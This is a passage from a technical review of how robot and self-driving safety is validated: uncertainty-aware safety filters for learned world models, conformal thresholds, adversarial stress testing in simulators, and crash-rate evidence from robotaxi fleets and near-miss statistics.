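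These ideas are still in use. Wang and colleagues list MOPO as a representative defence against errors in a model's dynamics. *Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) describes ensembles as well established for models whose state is a short list of quantities, such as joint angles and speeds. The evidence is much more mixed for the many newer world models that compress camera images into a learned description called a latent state.

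### A safety filter that treats the unfamiliar as a failure

Seo and colleagues used an ensemble in UNISafe, a safety filter for robots that plan from images. A safety filter lets the robot's ordinary policy act until an action would lead to danger, and then takes over.

They use a simulated car to show why a world model needs this help. During training, the car had never driven into one of two obstacles. When the car entered that obstacle in the model's predictions, it jumped out and reappeared somewhere safe.

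UNISafe starts with a classifier ℓ(z), which is negative when the latent state z is a failure. Avoiding failures one step ahead isn't enough, because a car 10 metres from a wall that needs 15 metres to stop hasn't crashed yet but can no longer avoid it. Reachability analysis finds such states by solving

V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), max<sub>a</sub> V(z′) }

where z′ is the state that follows action a. V(z) is the worst value of ℓ that the robot will meet if it always takes the safest action, so a negative V means that failure is unavoidable. UNISafe then replaces ℓ(z) with

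min{ ℓ(z), κ(ε − u) }

where u is the disagreement about the transition into z, ε is a threshold and κ is a positive constant. A transition with disagreement above ε now counts as a failure, and the filter also avoids states from which the robot could not escape such transitions.

In the main simulated test, a robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without dropping the top one. Seo and colleagues compared UNISafe with LatentSafe, the same kind of filter without the uncertainty term, on two policies. The harder version of the test varied the blocks' size, weight and friction.

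| Policy and setting | Failures, no filter | Failures, LatentSafe | Failures, UNISafe | Unfinished, no filter | Unfinished, UNISafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3, normal | 41% | 30% | 20% | 1% | 8% |
| Diffusion policy, normal | 44% | 51% | 15% | 4% | 28% |
| DreamerV3, hard | 52% | 49% | 22% | 0% | 14% |
| Diffusion policy, hard | 58% | 62% | 31% | 25% | 31% |

UNISafe reduced failures by about half or more in every row. LatentSafe, an overconfident filter, made the diffusion policy fail more often than it did with no filter.

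On a real robot playing Jenga, the team replayed 50 action sequences that had toppled the tower. The tower fell in 82% of replays with LatentSafe and 8% with UNISafe. Because all 50 sequences were failures, the test doesn't measure how often UNISafe would interrupt a harmless sequence.

The benefit shrinks as the training data include more failures. In another experiment with the simulated car, the data consisted of 1,000 careful drives and a varying number of random ones, some of which hit the obstacle. With 10 random drives, LatentSafe distinguished safe states from unsafe ones with a balanced accuracy of 79%, and UNISafe with 93%. With 500 random drives, both reached 97%.

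Seo and colleagues also trained a policy with LOMPO, which applies a penalty like MOPO's in a latent space. The policy failed in 63% of normal block trials and 95% of hard ones, and adding UNISafe reduced these rates to 26% and 36%. The penalty alone was not enough in these trials, although they report only one penalty weight.

### Discarding rollouts beyond the knowledge boundary

A developer can also use disagreement to decide which imagined rollouts a policy should learn from. *Perceiving the Knowledge Boundary* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, AAAI 2026) defines the knowledge boundary as the edge of the region where a world model's predictions are reliable, and locates it using the variance among five small networks.

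Disagreement among an ensemble's models normally grows as a rollout gets longer, so one method compares each imagined state with others at the same step. It flags a state if its disagreement is more than two standard deviations above that step's average, and discards a rollout if at least a quarter of its states are flagged. It also rewards the policy for visiting states with high disagreement, to collect data there.

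On a CARLA motorway task, their agent drove 502 metres per episode, compared with 391 for plain DreamerV3, and earned a higher reward. Its crash intensity was also higher, at 3,064 compared with 2,449. If crash intensity adds up over a drive, it was about the same per metre for both agents. The method made the agent better at its task without making it noticeably safer. This is unsurprising because discarding a rollout keeps false predictions out of training but doesn't teach the policy to avoid the situations that produced them.

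### Setting the threshold with conformal prediction

Any rule that rejects cases with high disagreement needs a threshold. Seo and colleagues set theirs using conformal prediction, which calculates the threshold from the scores of past cases.

Suppose an engineer has disagreement scores from 99 ordinary runs and is about to make another. If the 100 runs are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. The chance that it is no higher than the 95th smallest of the old scores is therefore at least 95%. In general, for N old scores and a permitted error rate α, the threshold is the score with rank

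(1 − α)(N + 1), rounded up

In the block task, UNISafe gives each run a single score, the level that 95% of its steps stay below. With 100 calibration runs and α = 0.05, the threshold is the 96th smallest score. At least 95% of new runs of the same kind will then have at least 95% of their steps below the threshold.

This guarantee limits false alarms but not missed dangers, because all the calibration runs come from familiar conditions. If the ensemble members happen to agree about an unfamiliar danger, their disagreement stays below the threshold and the ensemble misses the danger, even though the guarantee still holds.

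Engineers also use conformal prediction to bound a model's error, but its guarantee is an average over all drives. Suppose a bound must hold in 95% of drives, and 1% of drives are on ice. It could hold in 96% of the dry drives and none of the icy ones, because 0.99 × 96% is just over 95%. Calibrating separately for ice would solve this, but the engineer must know in advance that ice matters and have at least 19 icy drives for a 95% bound, or 999 for a 99.9% bound.

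### Why members can agree and be wrong

Suppose that the members' errors average zero, that each has standard deviation σ, and that any two have correlation ρ. The variance of the average error of K members is the sum of K variances and K(K − 1) covariances, divided by K²:

[Kσ² + K(K − 1)ρσ²] / K² = σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/K]

The expected disagreement, measured as a variance, is σ²(1 − ρ). With σ = 10, the corresponding standard deviations are:

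| Correlation between errors | Disagreement | Error of the mean, 5 members | Error of the mean, 100 members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 4.5 | 1.0 |
| 0.58 | 6.5 | 8.1 | 7.6 |
| 0.9 | 3.2 | 9.6 | 9.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |

As the correlation between the members' errors rises, the members disagree less while their average gets worse. Adding members barely helps, because it removes only the errors they don't share.

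The value 0.58 comes from *Wrong Together* (2026), which found that models simulating people's answers to questions shared 58% of their error variance. Those are not dynamics models, so the figure is only an illustration. Much of the shared error was the same in every country, so it cancelled when the models were used to compare countries. Disagreement among the models was a better guide to errors in these comparisons than to errors in the individual estimates. Similarly, when a planner compares options, an error cancels if it affects them all equally, but not if it makes one dangerous option look safe.

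Models in an ensemble can share errors because they share training data or a model form. Weather models trained on ERA5 all learn from data that understates cyclone winds. Aguilar Martín trained a linear model on data without wall contacts, and an ensemble of such models would predict, with almost no disagreement, that the cart passes through the wall.

### Testing disagreement when the world changes

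Khan and Šiljak tested this directly by changing the physics of a simulated task in which a robot pushes a T-shaped block. They trained three predictors for DINO-WM, a world model that uses a fixed, pretrained image encoder. Each predictor saw the last three real images and predicted one step ahead. The table compares 200 rollouts with identical ones in which nothing changed:

| Change | Error in the block's position | Disagreement |
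|---|---|---|
| Slippery floor | 2.79 times | 0.77 times |
| Much higher friction | 1.45 times | 1.07 times |
| Sudden shove, at that step | 11.2 times | 1.00 times |
| Different lighting, same physics | – | 1.13 times |

No predictor could have foreseen the shove, but two steps later, when the images showed the displaced block, disagreement had fallen to 0.74 times its usual level. An alarm set to go off in 5% of unchanged rollouts went off in only 2% of those on the slippery floor, while the harmless change of lighting caused the largest rise in disagreement.

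This seems to have happened because the predictors ignored how the block had been moving. When Khan and Šiljak replaced the earlier images with copies of the current one, which removed all signs of motion, errors on the slippery floor changed by less than 3%. The training data contained only one level of friction, so the current image and the action were nearly enough to predict the next image, and training did little to make the predictors use anything else. Additional ensemble members with different random weights would also ignore motion.

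The three predictors were trained for only about 5% as many steps as the published DINO-WM model, and the experiment covers a single task. But short training can't be the whole explanation, because the published model also ignored the block's motion.

In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) found the same weakness in UNISafe. They added a slippery zone, absent from the training data, in which a simulated car moved 1.5 times as fast. Disagreement was no higher inside the zone than outside it, and the car hit an obstacle. In Seo and colleagues' tests, by contrast, the danger came from unfamiliar positions and actions. An ensemble can detect inputs unlike its training data, but it may not detect when familiar inputs start to lead to different outcomes.

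Disagreement also becomes less informative over the long rollouts that planners use. Even in the unchanged block task, its rank correlation with the error fell from 0.56 one step ahead to 0.22 after 15 steps. Berger and colleagues found that, in the type of world model used in Dreamer, rollouts starting from unfamiliar states tended to drift back towards familiar ones. Disagreement then shrank even as the predictions got worse, and the predicted rewards could be too high. Khan and Šiljak did not see this drift in DINO-WM, where disagreement kept growing over 50 steps.

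Vakalis (2026), in *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, likewise found that disagreement ranked errors well only near the training data. For five predictors built on a fixed encoder, the correlation between disagreement and error was 0.68 when actions came from a policy trained for the task and 0.03 when actions were random.

### Comparing predictions with observations

A robot can also wait for the next observation and measure how wrong the prediction was. In Khan and Šiljak's slippery-floor test, this error doubled while ensemble disagreement fell.

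Cao and Bansal built a filter on this principle. It measures the distance between each predicted latent state and the one inferred from the camera, and uses recent distances to set a radius around the next prediction. It then judges the next action by the least safe state within that radius. The radius is a percentile of past errors, which the filter adjusts after every step:

α<sub>t+1</sub> = α<sub>t</sub> + λ(α − miss<sub>t</sub>)

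Here miss<sub>t</sub> is 1 if the error exceeded the radius and 0 otherwise, α is the target share of misses, and the radius is the percentile 1 − α<sub>t</sub>. With their settings of α = 0.2 and λ = 0.05, a radius at the 80th percentile moves to the 84th after a miss and to the 79th after a step without one.

This method, adaptive conformal inference, does not assume exchangeability. With these settings, the share of misses over T steps differs from 20% by at most 17/T, or 1.7 percentage points over 1,000 steps, however the world changes. But this bound also applies only to an average, so all the misses could fall in the seconds before a crash. Cao and Bansal also cap the radius, which loosens their own guarantee and again requires assuming that new runs resemble the calibration runs.

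In 480 runs with a real robot emptying a tomato from a dustpan into a bin, their filter and UNISafe both coped well when the tomato was suddenly jerked out of the pan. When the world model received delayed images, their filter rescued twice as many failing runs as the best of the other filters. Like Aguilar Martín's repair for the cart, their filter can't help if the first error is fatal.

Some warning signs need neither an ensemble nor a new observation. Hansen and Wang turn a predicted latent state into an image and back, and measure how much the state changes. They also measure how far a prediction shifts during its final denoising steps, and how much it varies with the random noise used to generate it. On 9,000 held-out sequences from familiar tasks, all three measures rose with the actual error. They also rose when there was a lot of motion, so Hansen and Wang divide them by the amount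 of motion.

Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues, in *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition*, use the mismatch between prediction and observation in the opposite way, to reject faulty sensor data. When their agent has several sensors, it keeps the combination that best matches the world model's prediction. If it has only one, it can use the prediction itself instead. This preserved performance under glare, blocked views and other noise. They did not test the method on real but unexpected hazards, where the same rule could discard the only sensor that had detected the danger.

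### The price of caution

A filter that intervenes too readily stops the robot from doing its job. In the block task, Seo and colleagues tried a version of UNISafe that didn't separate disagreement from ordinary randomness. It failed in 18% of trials, compared with 20% for the version that did, but left 28% unfinished, compared with 8%. With 1,000 trials, the difference in failures could be due to chance. Even if it is real, the more cautious version is better only if a failure is more than ten times as bad as an unfinished trial.

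Small changes to the threshold can also greatly affect the filter's accuracy. In one of the simulated car tests, the filter recognised 95% of unsafe states and 93% of safe ones at the calibrated threshold. Raising the threshold by 0.3 reduced the share of unsafe states recognised to 43%, while lowering it by 0.3 reduced the share of safe states recognised to 85%.

The members of an ensemble can disagree much of the time on more complicated tasks. Cao and Bansal tested UNISafe on a simulated arm placing a globe on a shelf, with the timing of the world model disturbed. UNISafe had the fewest failures of all the filters, but it often classed the situation as unfamiliar, and the arm repeatedly stalled. Cao and Bansal's own filter failed somewhat more often but completed more tasks.

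False alarms matter most when real dangers are rare. If one run in 10,000 contains an unfamiliar danger and the threshold flags 5% of ordinary runs, there are about 500 false alarms for each real one, even if disagreement catches every danger. A false alarm may only delay a robot arm, but one that stops a car on a motorway creates a new danger.

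## Adversarial search for failures in simulators

An ensemble can flag only situations that come up. Before deploying a system, engineers can also search a simulator for situations in which the system fails, instead of waiting for random rollouts to produce them. The search program, often called the adversary, controls things the simulator would otherwise set at random, such as the movements of other road users or sensor noise.

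A successful search shows how a system can fail, but not how often it does. If an adversary makes a car crash in 50 of 100 rollouts, that rate depends as much on the adversary as on the car. An unsuccessful search is only weak evidence that the system is safe. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) point out in *Adaptive Stress Testing* that a search generally can't prove that no failures exist. Formal verification can, by checking a mathematical model exhaustively, but it has difficulty with large systems.

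### The likeliest path to a failure

An adversary with complete freedom can cause an accident in almost any system. In an example from Lee and colleagues, an oncoming car swerves into the tested car's lane at the last moment, which no driver could avoid. Adaptive stress testing therefore looks for the most probable path to a failure. If x<sub>t</sub> is the random disturbance at step t and s<sub>t</sub> is the state, the adversary tries to maximise

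Σ ln p(x<sub>t</sub> | s<sub>t</sub>)

over all paths that end in a failure. Because it chooses every random input, engineers can replay the failure exactly.

Lee and colleagues used the method on prototypes of ACAS X, a system that helps aircraft avoid mid-air collisions. They also ran ACAS X alongside its predecessor, TCAS, and searched for encounters in which only ACAS X failed. Developers can use such a comparison to find where an update has made things worse, even without knowing the failure rate.

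Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, applied the method to a car approaching a pedestrian crossing. Their adversary controls how the pedestrian accelerates and how wrong the car's measurements of the pedestrian are. It learns by reinforcement learning from these rewards:

| Situation | Reward |
|---|---|
| The car hits the pedestrian | 0 |
| Time runs out without a collision | −10,000 − 1,000 × distance between car and pedestrian |
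| Any other step | −ln(1 + M) |

M is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far the disturbance is from its average, in units of its normal variation. The large penalty makes the adversary find a collision first, and the small ones then push it towards less unusual behaviour. The search found that the car ignored anyone who was not yet on the road, so it could react too late to a person moving quickly from the kerb. An engineer would want to fix that fault whatever its exact probability.

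The probabilities themselves are less trustworthy. The pedestrian model is a bell curve in which people hold their course on average and never react to the car, and Koren and colleagues leave a more realistic model to future work. The reward also doesn't match the bell curve's probabilities. One violent jolt with M = 10 lowers the adversary's reward by 2.4, while ten mild deviations with M = 1 lower it by 6.9 in total, so the jolt is penalized less. Under a bell curve, the log-probability falls with M²/2, so the jolt is about 3 × 10<sup>19</sup> times less likely than the ten mild deviations.

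Rewarding probable behaviour can also teach an adversary to take only likely actions and never reach a failure, as Koren and Kochenderfer (2020) warn in *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore*. The distance term in the table helps to prevent this, but for many systems nobody knows how to measure closeness to failure. They used Go-Explore, an algorithm designed for problems in which rewards give little guidance. In a similar pedestrian test, it found failures without the distance term in scenarios that other reinforcement-learning methods could not solve.

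Even a perfect search for the most likely path may miss the most common kind of failure. Suppose one kind of collision can happen in only one way, with a probability of 1 in a million, while another can happen in 1,000 slightly different ways, each with a probability of 1 in 100 million. Adaptive stress testing would return the first kind, although the second is ten times as common.

### Learning from agents that fail more often

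A good agent fails so rarely that an adversary has almost no failures to learn from. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) got around this by training a neural network on earlier, half-trained versions of the agent to predict failure from the starting conditions. They then drew many random starting conditions for the finished agent, ran it from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the agent failed.

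One agent drove a simulated racing car and failed if it hit a wall. The other controlled a simulated humanoid and failed if it fell. After training, a typical humanoid agent fell once in 110,000 episodes. At that rate, even 300,000 random episodes, about as many as the agent's whole training took, would have a 6.5% chance of including no falls.

Uesato and colleagues also used the predictor to estimate how often each agent failed. They sampled starting conditions with higher predicted failure rates more often, then corrected the estimate with importance weights. Because chance also affects what happens after the start, it is best to sample each starting condition in proportion to its natural frequency times the square root of its failure probability. If one start is 100 times as likely to fail as another equally common one, it should get 10 times as many runs.

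| Task | Random episodes | Guided episodes | Reported saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find one failure, driving | 1,000 | 5 | 198 times |
| Find one failure, humanoid | 110,000 | 33 | 3,100 times |
| Estimate the failure rate, driving | 11,000 | 750 | 14 times |
| Estimate the failure rate, humanoid | 510,000 | 15,000 | 34 times |

The first two rows give the median over five agents. In the last two rows, the estimate had to be within a factor of three of the true rate 95% of the time. Estimation saves far less than search because a search can stop at the first failure, whereas an estimate has to cover every common way of failing.

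The savings depend on the finished agent failing in much the same situations as earlier versions did. The predictor can be badly wrong about how often the agent fails, as long as it ranks situations well by their risk of failure. But if training removes the old weaknesses and leaves a new one, the predictor directs the search to the wrong situations. A simpler method, which retried the starting conditions that had caused failures in training, found no failures for one of the humanoid agents, although that agent could still fall.

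### Adversarial traffic that recovers natural crash rates

In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues trained simulated traffic to test automated cars. They first rewarded the traffic only for causing crashes. Ordinary reinforcement learning made no progress because 99.3% of time steps were uneventful. When they removed those steps, the traffic learned to cause crashes. In one case, three cars boxed in the tested car.

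To measure crash rates, they trained the traffic with a different objective. Only the most threatening vehicle departs from natural behaviour, and only at critical moments, as in Liu and colleagues' later Autoware tests. A neural network chooses the probability that this vehicle makes its most dangerous manoeuvre, and the program records the weights needed to convert the simulated crash rates into natural ones. Training penalises crashes with large weights, because a large weight means the traffic produces that crash too rarely for a precise estimate.

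On a simulated two-lane motorway, the tested car crashed in 0.32% of 400-metre drives, about 20,000 times as often as in natural traffic. After weighting, the estimated crash rate agreed with the natural rate of 1.58 in 10 million drives. Estimating that rate to within 30% took 91,000 drives on average, compared with 190 million in natural traffic.

Feng and colleagues checked the result against 234 million drives in natural simulated traffic. At the natural crash rate, that many drives produce only about 37 crashes, enough to confirm the total to within about 30% but not the rates of rarer crash types. The check was still worthwhile, because in another version the weighted estimate came out too low even though the traffic caused more and more crashes. In that version, the traffic collected its training data with the same behaviour it was learning.

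They also drove a real car running Autoware on two test tracks, feeding simulated vehicles into its sensor data. The estimates took 156 and 117 tests to reach a precision that would have taken 25 million and 21 million tests in natural traffic. Nobody could run that many track tests to check the estimates, so trusting them requires assuming that the adversary covered all the important ways to crash.

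### Steering a video model towards an accident

These adversaries move vehicles and pedestrians directly. A video world model generates the whole scene from the starting images, the robot's actions and random noise, so an adversary can't move individual vehicles or pedestrians. But if the images and actions are fixed, the noise determines the video, so an adversary can search for noise that produces an accident.

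Seo, Veer and colleagues (2026), in *STRESSDREAM*, do this with a written description such as "a collision occurs". A vision-language model watches the generated video and answers whether the event happened, which gives the score

ln P(yes) − ln P(no)

The program estimates how changing the noise would raise this score, adjusts the noise slightly, generates a new video, and repeats this 10 or 20 times. If the noise changes too much, it no longer resembles the noise the video model was trained on, and the video becomes nonsense. StressDream therefore penalises noise that has the wrong overall size, correlated values, or regular patterns.

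A small experiment tested whether StressDream finds accidents only where they can happen. A simulated car has a 20% chance of steering the wrong way at each step, and it fails if it comes within 25 cm of the centre of the area. Seo and colleagues took 5,000 combinations of starting position and planned steering, and simulated each one 10,000 times with the true dynamics to see whether it could fail. StressDream identified most of the combinations that could fail, with few false alarms. The best of ten random rollouts missed many possible failures. Without the penalties, StressDream produced failures for plans that were safe.

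They then tested it on Ctrl-World, a world model for robot arms that they had trained further on 100 to 250 recordings per task, including failures. For 100 recorded action sequences that had failed, they checked whether the model's video also showed a failure. The share that did (recall) rose from 54% without steering to 94% with it.

The lower figure doesn't prove that the world model underpredicts failure. If an action spills coffee half the time, a single video from a perfect model will show a spill only half the time, and the test used only cases in which the spill had happened. Steering mainly corrects this kind of sampling error. Recall alone is also easy to raise, since a model that always showed a failure would score 100%. The steered videos did show failures for some actions that had succeeded. Seo and colleagues argue that many of these actions were risky and succeeded by luck,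 but checking this would require repeating each action many times on the robot.

### Plausible is not the same as probable

StressDream's penalties keep the noise typical as a whole, which is a much weaker condition than keeping the event probable. For the driving model Vista, the noise consists of 921,600 random numbers. Their length, the square root of the sum of their squares, is nearly always within 2 or 3 of 960. Suppose the car ahead braked hard exactly when one particular number exceeded 6, which has a 1-in-a-billion chance. Raising that number from a typical value to 6 would add only about 0.02 to the length, which normally varies by about 0.7. The penalty would barely change, so it can't distinguish a 1-in-a-billion accident from a 1-in-10 one.

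*Gray Swan Factory* by Hakim and Agrawal (2026) applies the same idea to cyclones. In September 2022, Hurricane Fiona moved north across the Atlantic to Canada. Hakim and Agrawal searched for a small change in the weather two days earlier that would have sent the storm west towards the US coast, like Hurricane Sandy in 2012. They used NeuralGCM, a weather model that combines physical equations with learned corrections, and adjusted its starting state 1,000 times while penalising large changes.

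The altered storm turned west and its central pressure fell to 919 hPa, deeper than Sandy's 940 hPa. With a penalty ten times as strong, the central pressure was 950 hPa. Hakim and Agrawal say the choice of penalty is arbitrary, so the severity of the worst "plausible" storm depends partly on a setting the user picks.

None of 1,000 random changes of similar size produced anything close to the altered storm. By the rule of three, such changes would produce it less than 0.3% of the time, but the true rate could be 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a trillion. The storm also needed a mass of cold air at high altitude, which at one point reached −22 °C, slightly colder than any reading for the same date and hour at two Virginia weather stations since the early 1960s. Hakim and Agrawal suggest that the odds of such cold air coinciding with a hurricane could be a starting point for estimating the storm's probability.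 Their model is too coarse to represent a hurricane's core, and they don't know how much this affects the result.

### Dangers the simulator cannot show

Seo and colleagues also tried to steer the original version of Vista, which had not been trained on collisions, into showing one, but it couldn't. In one example, the other vehicle vanished as the two cars were about to meet. Random videos from a version trained on collisions matched the description of a collision better than steered videos from the original. The search failed because of a gap in the training data, so its failure is not evidence that the car is safe.

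Hand-written simulators also have gaps. Feng and colleagues varied the road layout and the behaviour of other vehicles, but not the weather or roadworks, so their adversary could not have found a crash on ice.

An adversarial search in a learned simulator favours situations whose danger the model overstates, whereas a planner favours actions whose danger the model understates. Some of the failures the search finds will therefore be false, so engineers need to reproduce each failure in a better simulator or on a test track before redesigning anything.

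Much of the current work on realism in driving videos concerns how the scene looks and moves. Seo and colleagues used StressDream to steer Vista towards videos in which the tested car closes the gap to the car ahead. With the penalties, the car ahead stayed where it was while the tested car moved forward. Without them, the car ahead slid backwards and its shape became distorted. Scores on WorldModelBench, which automatically rates videos for physics and common sense, fell as the steering continued, but fell less with the penalties. Measures of whether objects keep their shape and depth from frame to frame showed the same pattern.

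None of these scores measures how often a scene would occur on a real road. Yan and colleagues addressed that kind of realism by correcting their traffic model's crash rates, but they worked with vehicle movements, not video. Computing time is another obstacle for video models. Steering one Vista scene through 20 rounds takes about half an hour on one high-end graphics processor, and each scene lasts only 2.5 seconds.

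### Searching for a world model's own mistakes

An adversary can also test the world model itself by searching for situations where its predictions are most wrong. *Where World Models Break* (Shi, Liang and colleagues, 2026) limits the search to situations that the real environment could start from or actions that it would accept. Its method, BasinLens, uses past results to estimate where errors are likely to be large, and also changes one feature at a time in the worst cases found so far.

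In the main BasinLens experiment, a robot pushes a T-shaped block, and the search chooses the starting positions of the robot and the block and the position of the goal. Each search could test 64 of the 12,016 valid combinations. BasinLens found an error above a set threshold in 54.7% of searches, compared with 40.6% for a standard search method and 10.9% for random choice. The difference between BasinLens and the standard method could be due to chance.

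A search that keeps the worst of many noisy results will exaggerate how bad the failures are, for the same reason that a planner is too optimistic about its best plan. Shi and colleagues therefore reran the selected cases with new random seeds, which change the chance events in each run. On a smaller set of 576 combinations, the cases found by BasinLens had an average error score of 1.31, compared with 1.29 for cases found by random choice and 1.19 for the environment's default start. BasinLens therefore added little over random choice on this set.

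To check whether the errors were isolated, they tested a third set with one position moved by a single grid step and new seeds. The average error was 1.25 around the worst cases and 0.55 around randomly chosen ones. The model was therefore unreliable across whole regions, which matters more for planning than a mistake at a single point.

Shi and colleagues stress that "validity does not imply prevalence", so they do not estimate how often a robot would meet these cases. A large prediction error also does not always mean that the model underestimated danger. In a task with a wall, they found 92 starting configurations from which the robot passed through an opening but the model predicted it would stay on the same side. A planner using that model would be too pessimistic about the route.

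The largest prediction errors did not clearly harm planning the most. Shi and colleagues compared a planner that used the world model with one that used the true simulator, and measured how much closer each brought the block to its goal. The planner using the world model made 0.44 units less progress in the cases with the largest errors, 0.47 less in cases with middling errors and 0.33 less in random cases. Each group had only four cases, but the result suggests that fixing only the worst predictions may leave much of this shortfall in place.

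### Retraining on the failures that a search finds

Training a system on the failures a search has found makes the danger look more common than it is, as training on staged failures does. For example, if the search finds a failure in which a pedestrian sprints out from behind a parked van, a car trained on many such sprints may learn to slow down for every van.

Weighting each found failure by its natural probability would avoid this, provided the probability is known. Feng and colleagues suggest that their weighted near misses could be used for training, but left this to later work. Many adversarial methods produce no weights, and their scenarios may never occur naturally. Uesato and colleagues trained their driving agent partly on adversarially chosen tracks, and fewer than 20 of its training tracks could have come from the normal distribution. They did not measure whether this worsened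 its ordinary driving. A developer can check by testing the retrained system on an untouched set of ordinary drives.

Seo and colleagues used their imagined failures more cautiously, to reweight demonstrations and never as training data. They started with 40 successful demonstrations of each robot task and steered the world model towards failure for each one. If the imagined version failed, they reduced that demonstration's weight from 1 to 0.1. They applied the weight both when drawing examples and when calculating the training loss, so a flagged demonstration had about a hundredth of the usual influence. In 20 real trials per task, the policy succeeded 71% of the time, compared with 39% when all demonstrations had equal weight.

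This is a large improvement on real robots. The result doesn't show how much the steering contributed, because the comparison did not include a version that reduced the weights using ordinary, unsteered videos. The method also gives a demonstration the same low weight whether its imagined failure would happen once in ten attempts or once in a million. Too much caution does little harm when the risk is spilled coffee beans, but a car trained this way could learn to avoid many manoeuvres that are safe in practice.

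## Crash records from real roads

The results of an adversarial search or an importance-sampling run describe a simulator. To find out whether they hold on real roads, a developer has to compare them with recorded crashes. Robotaxi fleets have now driven enough miles to allow this comparison for ordinary crashes, but not for fatal ones.

### How many miles it takes to bound a death rate

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to safety*, calculated how far automated cars would have to drive to show that they are at least as safe as human drivers. On American roads, 1.09 people died for every 100 million miles driven. Call this rate r per mile. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that automated cars do no worse takes a death-free record of

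n ≈ 3.0 / r = 3.0 / (1.09 × 10<sup>−8</sup>) ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take twelve and a half years to cover the distance.

A death during the test doesn't end it, but the cars then have to drive further. With one death allowed, cars with the human death rate would pass with a probability of e<sup>−rn</sup>(1 + rn), which falls to 5% when rn is 4.74. The same reasoning gives the other rows:

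| Deaths in the record | Miles needed for 95% confidence that the rate is at most 1.09 per 100 million |
|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million |
| 1 | 435 million |
| 2 | 578 million |
| 5 | 965 million |

Passing this test only puts an upper bound on the death rate. Estimating the rate to within 20% requires about (1.96/0.2)<sup>2</sup>, or 96, deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles of driving at the human rate. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone cannot provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries.

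The calculation also assumes that the system and how people use it stay the same, which Lorenzo Strigini describes as invariance in a quote in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list post by Jones (2025). Real fleets get new software and move to new cities. Suppose a company drives 275 million miles without a death, 95% of them on city streets and 5% on freeways. The freeway miles total under 14 million, so the freeway death rate could still be as high as 22 per 100 million miles, 20 times the national average.

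### Waymo's mileage and crash comparisons

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has by far the most relevant published record. It reports that its cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, up from 220.6 million at the end of March. At that pace, the fleet would have passed 275 million miles in July.

That doesn't complete Kalra and Paddock's test, which also requires the miles to be free of deaths. In January 2025 a speeding car hit a line of stopped vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another car. The national rate counts each death once, however many vehicles are involved, so counting every fatal crash that involves a Waymo would be too strict. Counting only deaths that a Waymo causes would be a closer match, but would require someone to judge fault.

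Injury crashes are common enough for a much firmer comparison. Waymo reports 841 fewer of them than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a reduction of 82%, which implies about 1,026 expected crashes and 185 actual ones. A count of 185 typically varies by chance by no more than about 15% either way, too little to explain the difference. An error in the human benchmark could matter more, but even if the benchmark were twice as high as it should be, Waymo would still have had 64% fewer injury crashes. For crashes with a serious injury or worse, Waymo reports a reduction of 95%.

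The insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety compared Waymo's crash rate with that of human drivers over about 50 million miles, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). It found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, a 68% reduction. Waymo's rate corresponds to about 64 crashes, so allowing for chance in that count alone, the reduction is between 60% and 76%. This figure and Waymo's own 82% can both be right, because the two comparisons cover different miles and different kinds of crash. The reduction may also vary between cities, and CarScoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) singles out Austin as an exception.

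Crash counts can be misleading without mileage. Enrico (2026) reports in *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled as its fleet grew, but its crash rate per mile fell. If crashes triple while mileage quadruples, for example, the rate drops by a quarter.

All of these studies compare an automated car with human drivers. They are good evidence about the car on the roads it has driven, but they don't compare its crash rate with a simulator's prediction, so they neither support nor undermine any world model.

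### Extrapolating from near misses

Near misses are much more common than crashes, so a developer can learn from them sooner. The 100-Car study, which filmed everyday driving around Washington, DC in the early 2000s, recorded 761 near-crashes and 69 crashes. Extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest and smallest values in a sample, offers a way to estimate how often crashes happen from data on near misses.

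Time to collision is the time until two road users would touch if both kept their present speed and direction. For each encounter, take the lowest value it reached and put a minus sign in front, so that a higher X means more danger and X = 0 means contact. Then choose a threshold u that only near misses exceed. For a wide range of distributions, and a high enough threshold, the amount by which X exceeds u approximately follows a generalised Pareto distribution:

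P(X > u + y given X > u) ≈ (1 + ξy/σ)<sup>−1/ξ</sup>

Here σ sets the scale and ξ the shape. When ξ is zero, the formula becomes e<sup>−y/σ</sup>. A positive ξ means a heavy tail, and a negative one means X has an upper limit.

If a near miss is any encounter with a time to collision below 2 seconds, then u is −2 and contact lies 2 seconds beyond it. So

P(crash) ≈ P(near miss) × (1 + 2ξ/σ)<sup>−1/ξ</sup>

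Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 encounters are near misses and σ is 0.5 seconds. The predicted number of crashes depends heavily on ξ:

| Shape ξ | Predicted crashes in 100,000 encounters |
|---|---|
| −0.25 | 0 |
| −0.2 | 0.3 |
| −0.1 | 6 |
| 0 | 18 |
| 0.1 | 35 |

In the first row, the upper limit of X falls exactly at contact, so the model gives a crash zero probability. If the true ξ is −0.1, its maximum likelihood estimate has a standard error of about 0.03 with 1,000 near misses and 0.09 with 100. With 100, a 95% interval covers nearly all the ξ values in the table. The estimate of σ would also shift and offset part of the difference, but predictions from a small sample remain very uncertain.

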